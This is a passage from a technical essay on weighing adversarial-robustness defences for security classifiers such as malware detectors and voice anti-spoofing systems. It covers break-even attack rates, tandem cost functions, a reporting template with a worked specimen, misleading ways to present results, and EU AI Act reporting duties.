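The same formula gives break-even shares for published results. Forbidding negative weights in Fleshman and colleagues' n-gram malware detector lowered its recall without an attack by 10.2 points and raised its recall under attack from 0 to 88.5%. The break-even share is 10%, but only at an FPR of 8% to 9%, which is impractical. In Li and colleagues' study of Windows malware, training on altered versions of only the recent programs lowered clean TPR by 0.3 points and raised TPR under the MalGuise attack by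 an estimated 5 points, so the break-even share is 5% to 6%. The 0.3-point drop may be noise, in which case the true share could be several times higher or zero. Training on altered versions of the older programs as well lowered TPR both with and without the attack, so no share of attacked positives could justify it.

The formula also gives a non-inferiority margin. If an operator expects attackers to alter at least a tenth of positives, and the defence gains 18 points under attack, the largest acceptable loss on clean data is 18 × 0.1/0.9, or 2 points.

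The formula assumes that every missed positive does equal harm. That assumption needs checking before anyone relies on these figures, because attackers who take the trouble to disguise a file may also do more damage with it. If missing an attacked positive does r times as much harm as missing an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes L/(L + rG). With r = 5, the robust rule's break-even share at an FPR of 1% falls from 77% to 40%.

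### Adding the cost of false alarms

When the defence also changes the FPR, the operator has to put false alarms and missed positives on one scale. Let p be the base rate, the share of positives among all inputs, and suppose that missing one positive costs as much as R false alarms. The expected cost per input, counted in false alarms, is then

pR(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR.

A rise in FPR is worthwhile only if TPR rises by at least k times as much, where k = (1 − p)/(pR). On Axelsson's network, p is 2 in 100,000. If a missed intrusion does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms (R = 1,000), k is about 50, so a defence that raises FPR by 0.05 points must raise TPR by at least 2.5 points. The defence in the earlier example raises it by 20, so it is worth having. If R is 100, the required rise is about 25 points, and the same defence does more harm than good.

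Putting this into the break-even formula gives

break-even share = (L + kΔ)/(L + G),

where Δ is the rise in FPR. Take the compromise rule, and suppose that its FPR turns out to be 1.1% instead of 1.0%, with its TPRs unchanged and R = 10. If 1% of inputs are positive, the break-even share rises from 40% to 45%. If only 0.1% are positive, it rises to 86%. The rarer the positives, the more a small slip in FPR matters. A result above 100% means that no amount of attacking would justify the defence.

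On the ROC plot, k is the slope of a line along which the expected cost stays the same. As Cárdenas and colleagues explain, the best operating point is where the highest line of that slope touches the curve. When two curves cross, the better system is therefore the one whose curve touches the higher line. If positives are rare enough or false alarms costly enough, the line becomes so steep that it touches the curve only at the bottom left corner, where the system never raises an alarm. The operator would then do better without the detector, whatever its AUC. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* likewise argues, against what it calls common advice, that a detector's value depends on costs and the hostility of its environment as well as its ROC curve.

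### Scoring a detector and a recogniser together

This calculation is most developed in voice authentication. A bank's recogniser checks whether a caller's voice matches the account holder's, and a separate detector tries to reject recorded or synthetic speech before it reaches the recogniser. Competitions used to rank these detectors without considering the recogniser, using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal.

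Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, proposed a tandem detection cost function, which scores the two components as one system. There are three kinds of caller: genuine users, ordinary impostors who use their own voices, and attackers who use fake speech, called spoofs. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, simplified the function to three costs:

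t-DCF = C₁π₁[a + (1 − a)m] + C₂π₂(1 − a)i + C₃π₃bs.

Here π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the shares of genuine users, impostors and spoofs among callers, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the costs of an error on each. The detector rejects a share a of real human speech and passes a share b of spoofs. With spoofs as the positive class, a is its FPR and b is 1 minus its TPR. Speaker verification papers treat genuine speech as the positive class, so they call a the miss rate and b the false alarm rate. The recogniser rejects a share m of genuine users and accepts a share i of impostors and a share s of spoofs.

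The last term counts a spoof only if both components let it through. If a crude fake sounds nothing like the account holder, the recogniser will reject it, so it doesn't matter if the detector misses it. The detector therefore reduces the term only by catching spoofs that would have fooled the recogniser.

In the hypothetical bank below, rejecting a genuine user costs 1 and accepting anyone else costs 10, as in the 2018 paper. Excluding spoofs, 99% of callers are genuine. The recogniser rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 2% of impostors and 60% of spoofs. Detector A rejects 2% of human speech and passes 10% of spoofs, while detector B rejects 5% of human speech and passes 2% of spoofs.

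| Spoofs among callers | No detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| 10% | 0.620 | 0.097 | 0.075 |

When 0.1% of calls are spoofs, the bank does best with no detector, because even detector A turns away too many customers for each fraud it stops. Detector A is cheapest when spoofs make up about 0.4% to 5.7% of calls, and detector B is cheapest above that.

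Rankings of real detectors change in the same way. Kinnunen and colleagues rescored ten entries from a 2017 competition on detecting replayed recordings. When they assumed that 1% of callers were spoofs, the entry with the second-best equal error rate (12.4%) had a tandem cost of 0.0984, while the tenth-place entry (21.2%) had a lower cost of 0.0914. When they assumed 5%, the second-place entry had the lower cost, 0.185 compared with 0.255. These costs use the best threshold in hindsight, so a deployed detector would probably do worse.

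The function multiplies the two components' error rates, which is right only if their errors are independent for each kind of caller. It also needs a system with two separate components. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version for systems of any design, which counts errors in the final decision. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) trained a system to minimise a-DCF directly, and reports that a-DCF was the main measure in one of the two tracks of the ASVspoof 5 competition.

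### When nobody knows the attack rate

All of these formulas need an estimate of how often attacks happen, which operators rarely have. Kinnunen and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that nobody can determine the true rate of spoofing, since anyone able to count the spoofs could already detect them. They recommend assuming a reasonable value. A critic could object that the assumed value then decides the ranking, as it did for the two entries above.

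*t-EER* (2023) introduces a tandem version of the equal error rate that needs no costs, and one form of it has an operating point that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. This makes it convenient for comparing designs in a laboratory. But a bank that turns away customers to stop fraud is implicitly weighing one against the other, and it can't judge whether the trade is worth it from a measure that leaves out costs and attack rates.

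A better reply is to report the result over a range of attack rates, because an operator seldom needs to know the exact rate, only which side of the break-even point it lies on. A bank that estimates that spoofs make up 0.5% to 5% of calls should choose detector A, which is better throughout that range. A bank that estimates 2% to 10% cannot be sure which detector is better, but by the table's figures the wrong choice would cost it at most about 0.02 per call, far less than having no detector.

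A harder form of the objection is that attackers respond to the defence, so the share of attacked positives is not fixed. Suppose an operator uses the compromise rule at an FPR of 1% and finds that attackers have altered only 10% of positives. This is below the break-even share of 40%, so dropping the defence seems better, since overall TPR would rise from 82% to 89% if the share stayed at 10%. But the share may be low because the defence makes altering files less worthwhile. If dropping it raised the share to 60%, TPR would fall to 43%. The comparison has to use the share expected without the defence for the undefended system and the share expected with it for the defended system.

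Cárdenas and colleagues handle this by letting a hypothetical intruder choose the attack rate from an interval, and also lower the TPR and raise the FPR within set limits. They then prefer the detector with the smallest worst-case loss. In the weak-features example, if the attacker can choose any share from 10% to 60%, the compromise is best, with a worst-case TPR of 47%, compared with 43% for the best clean rule and 29% for the fully robust rule. If the interval runs to 100%, the robust rule is best, with 23%, compared with 19% for the compromise and 5% for the best clean rule. An overcautious upper limit can therefore lead an operator to accept much worse performance on clean data to guard against a campaign that never comes.

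Forecasting the attacker's choices is less pessimistic. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) object that game-theoretic models usually assume each side knows the other's payoffs, which is unrealistic in security. Their method draws many plausible values for what the attacker gains from evasion, what an attack costs, and how likely the attacker thinks detection is. It finds the attacker's best choice for each draw, then estimates the probability of each attack as the share of draws in which that attack is chosen. An operator could run the forecast with and without the defence to get the two shares the comparison needs. The gains and costs are still guesses, so the operator should repeat the forecast with different values and see whether the decision changes.

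## What an honest report contains

To weigh up a defence, an operator needs to know how much it lowers the detection rate on clean data and how much it raises that rate under attack, both measured at a false positive rate close to the one the operator will use. Evaluations often omit one of these numbers or measure the two under different conditions. The template below lets readers repeat the comparison with their own costs and attack rates.

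### A reporting template

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | All four ROC curves, built from the same original inputs | Together they show the clean cost, the attacked gain and where on the curve each occurs |
| Summary figures | AUC, and TPR at stated FPRs, including the one at which the system will run | AUC includes FPRs that the operator will never use |
| Thresholds | Which data set them, and the FPR they then gave on the test data | A threshold chosen on the test data may not give the same FPR in use |
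| Threat model | What the attacker knows and wants, which classes they alter, and the perturbation budget | Almost any classifier looks robust against a weak enough attacker |
| Attack effort | Every attack and its settings, with the steps, queries or hours spent | A longer or better search may find a lower attacked curve |
| Abstentions | The share of harmless inputs, ordinary positives and attacked positives refused, and how the curves count them | Leaving refusals out can make a costly filter look free |
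| Intervals | A 95% interval for each difference, with the number of inputs and training runs | A small test can hide a large clean cost |
| Subgroups | TPR and FPR for each source, language, malware family or patient group | A small average loss can fall entirely on one group |
| Base rate | The expected share of positives, and the false alarms per day that follow | FPR alone doesn't show the workload |
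| Computing cost | Extra training time, and extra time or computation per input | The same money might buy more protection elsewhere |

An honest report describes the test inputs as well as counting them. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a linear detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. Recall was 96.4% when the malware came from Chinese app stores and 84.6% when it came from Google Play, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. A defence that stopped it from using that address would appear to lower performance on clean inputs, but the lost performance would have been of no use in practice.

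The description of attack effort should also include whether the developers trained and tested the defence on the same attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that an adversarially trained model can overfit to its training attack, in which case testing with that attack overstates the model's robustness. They also note that a system may be allowed to refuse attacked inputs but still have to classify merely noisy ones. The report should therefore list refusals of noisy inputs separately.

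The example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones shows how much a subgroup can lose. Suppose a tenth of positives belong to a family whose strong feature looks exactly like a negative's. At an FPR of 1%, the best clean rule detects 89% of that family, and the compromise rule detects 30%. Across all positives, the detection rate falls only from 97% to 83%.

### A completed specimen

The sample report below treats the best clean rule from that example as the undefended system and the compromise rule as the defended one. It leaves out the unusual family. Suppose the evaluators tested both systems on 2,000 positives and 100,000 negatives, and the results matched the model exactly. Differences use unrounded values.

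| Measure | Undefended clean | Defended clean | Clean cost | Undefended attacked | Defended attacked | Attacked gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.694 | 0.844 | 0.151 ± 0.008 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 98.4% | 89.5% | 8.9 ± 1.3 points | 5.4% | 18.5% | 13.2 ± 1.6 points |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 91.7% | 68.7% | 22.9 ± 1.9 points | 0.9% | 4.9% | 4.0 ± 0.9 points |

A second table gives the conditions behind those numbers.

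| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating point | FPR of 1% |
| Thresholds | Set on a separate 100,000 negatives. Undefended: 0.20 for 1% FPR and 1.91 for 0.1%. Defended: 0.60 and 1.45 |
| Threat model | The attacker knows every weight, alters only positives, and can change each feature by up to 0.4 |
| Attack effort | Exact worst case from a formula, so no better attack exists within the budget |
| Abstentions | None |
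| Intervals | 95%, paired by input, with both rules and all thresholds held fixed |
| Subgroups | None in this model |
| Base rate | 1%. With 10,000 inputs a day, both systems raise 99 false alarms |
| Computing cost | No change, since both rules multiply 101 features by 101 weights |

The base rate changes how good these figures look. With no attackers, the undefended system raises 98 true alarms and 99 false ones a day, so about half its alarms are real. If attackers altered every positive, 5% of the undefended system's alarms would be real, compared with 16% of the defended system's.

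Most readers will remember only the summary, so it should contain the operating point, both changes and the condition under which the defence pays off. For the specimen, two sentences are enough:

> At a false positive rate of 1%, the defence lowers detection of unaltered positives from 98% to 89%, and raises detection of positives that a fully informed attacker has changed by up to 0.4 per feature from 5% to 19%. It detects more positives overall only if attackers alter more than about 40% of them.

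An operator who runs at an FPR of 0.1% would need a different summary. At that rate, detection of unaltered positives falls from 92% to 69%, detection of altered positives rises from 1% to 5%, and the break-even share is 85%.

### Misleading ways to present the same results

A developer could use accurate figures from the specimen and still mislead. "Our hardened detector has an AUC of 0.994" is true, but it describes only one of the four curves. A reader can't tell from it whether the defence reduced performance on clean data or helped against attackers. An adequate report would state at least that clean AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.994 and attacked AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.844.

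Even the corrected version would mislead an operator who runs the classifier at 0.1% FPR. Measured by AUC, the defence's gain is about 30 times its loss, and it gives a net benefit once attackers alter 3% of positives. At 0.1% FPR, the loss is nearly six times the gain. That operator needs the last row of the specimen, with the AUC row only as a supplement.

Another error is to take the clean and attacked results from different thresholds. A developer might report that the hardened detector catches 89% of unaltered positives at an FPR of 1% and 56% of altered ones, when the 56% comes from a lower threshold with an FPR of 10%. The correct pairs are 89% and 19% at an FPR of 1%, or 99% and 56% at 10%. This mistake can happen by accident, such as when an evaluation script picks the best threshold separately for each dataset.

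Defences with adjustable strength allow a similar error. The table shows the results at an FPR of 1% as the weight on each weak feature changes.

| Weight on each weak feature | Clean TPR | Attacked TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 (undefended) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 97.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.05 (specimen) | 89.5% | 18.5% |
| 0 | 37.2% | 23.4% |

The claim "Our method catches up to 97% of unaltered positives and up to 23% of altered ones" combines the row for 0.1 with the row for 0, so no operator could deploy a system that achieves both rates. Publishing the whole table avoids this problem because each clean result appears next to the attacked result from the same setting.

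Plotting the rows as points makes them easier to compare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a Pareto plot, with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. A setting is inefficient if another does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. Here a weight of 0.3 is inefficient, because 0.2 does better on both clean and attacked data. None of the other four beats another on both, so choosing among them depends on how often attacks happen and how serious each error is.

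The last common error is reporting an attack detector's AUC as the system's. One detector in the section on input filters flagged 80% of disguised positives and 3% of unaltered inputs. Under the equal-spread normal model, its AUC for spotting disguised inputs is 0.973, but adding it lowered the system's clean AUC from 0.980 to 0.952. A report should give the ROC curve for the system's final decisions, counting every flag and refusal, and present the detector's AUC as a design detail.

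### What existing guidance asks for

Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have each covered part of the template. Carlini and colleagues say that omitting clean accuracy can invalidate an evaluation. They argue that if attacks are very unlikely and errors on attacked inputs do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. For defences that refuse inputs, they suggest a ROC curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes. That curve describes the refusal mechanism, so it cannot replace the system's own four curves. Their checklist mostly concerns the strength of the attack, and it has no item on base rates or on how to weigh a loss of performance on clean inputs against a gain on attacked ones.

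For operators who need few false alarms, Arp and colleagues recommend drawing ROC curves only up to a practical FPR and reporting partial AUC over that range. In one of their examples, with 100 negatives for every positive, a detector with a TPR of 99% at an FPR of 1% raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Neglecting base rates is one of ten pitfalls they describe in security research. Others include tuning thresholds on test data, using unsuitable performance measures and assuming unrealistic threat models.

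They also recommend reporting precision and recall when positives are rare, but warn that precision looks too good if positives make up a larger share of the test set than of real traffic. A defence evaluated on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files has this problem, which is another reason to publish TPR and FPR, so that readers can apply their own base rate.

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten pitfalls in every one. Unsuitable measures and unsuitable threat models each affected more than half of the papers, at least in part. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. They were published in the decade before 2020, so practice may have improved, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends that researchers read the list before they design an experiment.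 None of the ten pitfalls concerns failing to report how much a defence reduces performance on clean data, so a paper could avoid them all and still publish only the defended system's results, provided that it compared them with other detectors.

NIST's taxonomy addresses the trade-off most directly. Vassilev and colleagues write that a system optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair, and that evaluators should measure these properties together for every new defence, though they admit this takes more resources. They also complain that papers on attacks and defences routinely report results that readers cannot compare, because the assumptions and methods differ. But their discussion of the trade-off labels the axes of the Pareto plot only "accuracy" and "adversarial robustness", without specifying an FPR or a threshold, so two developers could follow the advice and still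 produce plots that nobody could compare. Following the taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately let organisations decide how much risk to accept.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) is a general specification for measuring classifier performance. It covers ROC curves, AUC and precision–recall curves, as well as delay, throughput and energy use. Its statistical methods include McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers by the inputs on which they disagree, and corrections for multiple comparisons. These corrections matter when a developer tries 20 versions of a defence and reports the one that reduces performance on clean inputs the least. None of the clauses is about attacks or robustness, so a developer could use the specification's methods for each of the four curves but would need another source for how to produce the curves under attack.

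### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this reporting compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples.

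*Article 13* requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them. A provider who knows that disguising inputs cuts detection from 98% to 5% therefore seems obliged to disclose it. The instructions must also cover computing resources and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must describe any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance and how those changes affect performance. One such change might be a hardened mode that the operator switches on during an attack.

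These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An ordinary spam filter would probably fall outside both lists, while a classifier for medical scans could well fall under Annex I.

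Neither article mentions that robustness can reduce accuracy or calls for results from before and after a defence. A provider could declare a clean AUC for the hardened system, describe its attack tests separately, and never show how much the hardening reduced performance. The Act also leaves the choice of metrics open. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow that choice.

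Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests filling some of these gaps by basing the instructions on model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model's uses and performance. The specimen's two tables would fit in such a card. Schnurr also suggests agreeing on metrics and test sets separately for each field. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and its project had support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

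He also proposes a minimum for "appropriate" accuracy: the average human accuracy on the task, or the accuracy of a commonly used non-AI system if that is higher. A provider could fall below this minimum only by showing that the system's benefits outweigh the risks of its lower accuracy. Applied to clean data, this would limit how much accuracy a provider could give up for robustness. If the minimum were 90%, a defence that lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 92% would pass, but one that lowered it to 88% would need that justification, however much it improved accuracy under attack.

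### What developers may withhold

Some details help attackers more than they help readers. A developer can reasonably withhold working attack inputs, the list of words or features a filter checks for, and the test set, since others could tune their attacks or models to it. If exact traffic figures are commercially sensitive, readers can still estimate the workload from a range for the base rate.

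Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that depends on such secrets only if the secrets are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the number.

An exact threshold fails both conditions. The operator cannot replace it freely, because moving it changes FPR and TPR. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the decisions can find the boundary by trial. They start with one input the system blocks and one it passes, test an input halfway between, and repeat with whichever half still contains the boundary. Where such intermediate inputs exist, ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. Evaluators should therefore measure the attacked curve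 as if the attacker knew the threshold.

A public report can omit the threshold's numerical value if it explains how the developer set the threshold and gives the resulting FPR and TPR. A raw score such as 0.60 adds little for readers without the model. Someone with a copy of the model and a collection of harmless files could estimate the threshold from the published FPR, but they could test attacks on their own copy anyway. Hiding the FPR would therefore mostly keep operators from learning how many false alarms to expect.

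If a vendor publishes that its scanner catches only 30% of one malware family, criminals may switch to that family, but if it publishes only the average, customers who face that family will overestimate their protection. One compromise is to publish the lowest subgroup TPR without naming the subgroup and give customers the full breakdown in confidence, though this works only for a while because attackers can buy the product too.

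Whatever else the developer withholds, they must report the threat model, the attack effort, how abstentions were treated, and both systems' clean and attacked results at the operating FPR. They should also state what kind of information they withheld and whether the attackers in the test had it. If a detector catches 60% of altered files when attackers don't know the filter's word list and 10% when they do, most of its protection depends on the list staying secret. The developer can show this by publishing both figures, without disclosing any words on the list.

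Carlini and colleagues go further and recommend releasing the code and the version of the trained model that produced the published results. Without them, checking a claim takes far more work. In one study of published defences, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. A security vendor that refuses to release either can instead give an independent evaluator the complete system, with its raw scores and any secrets, and let the evaluator publish the four curves.
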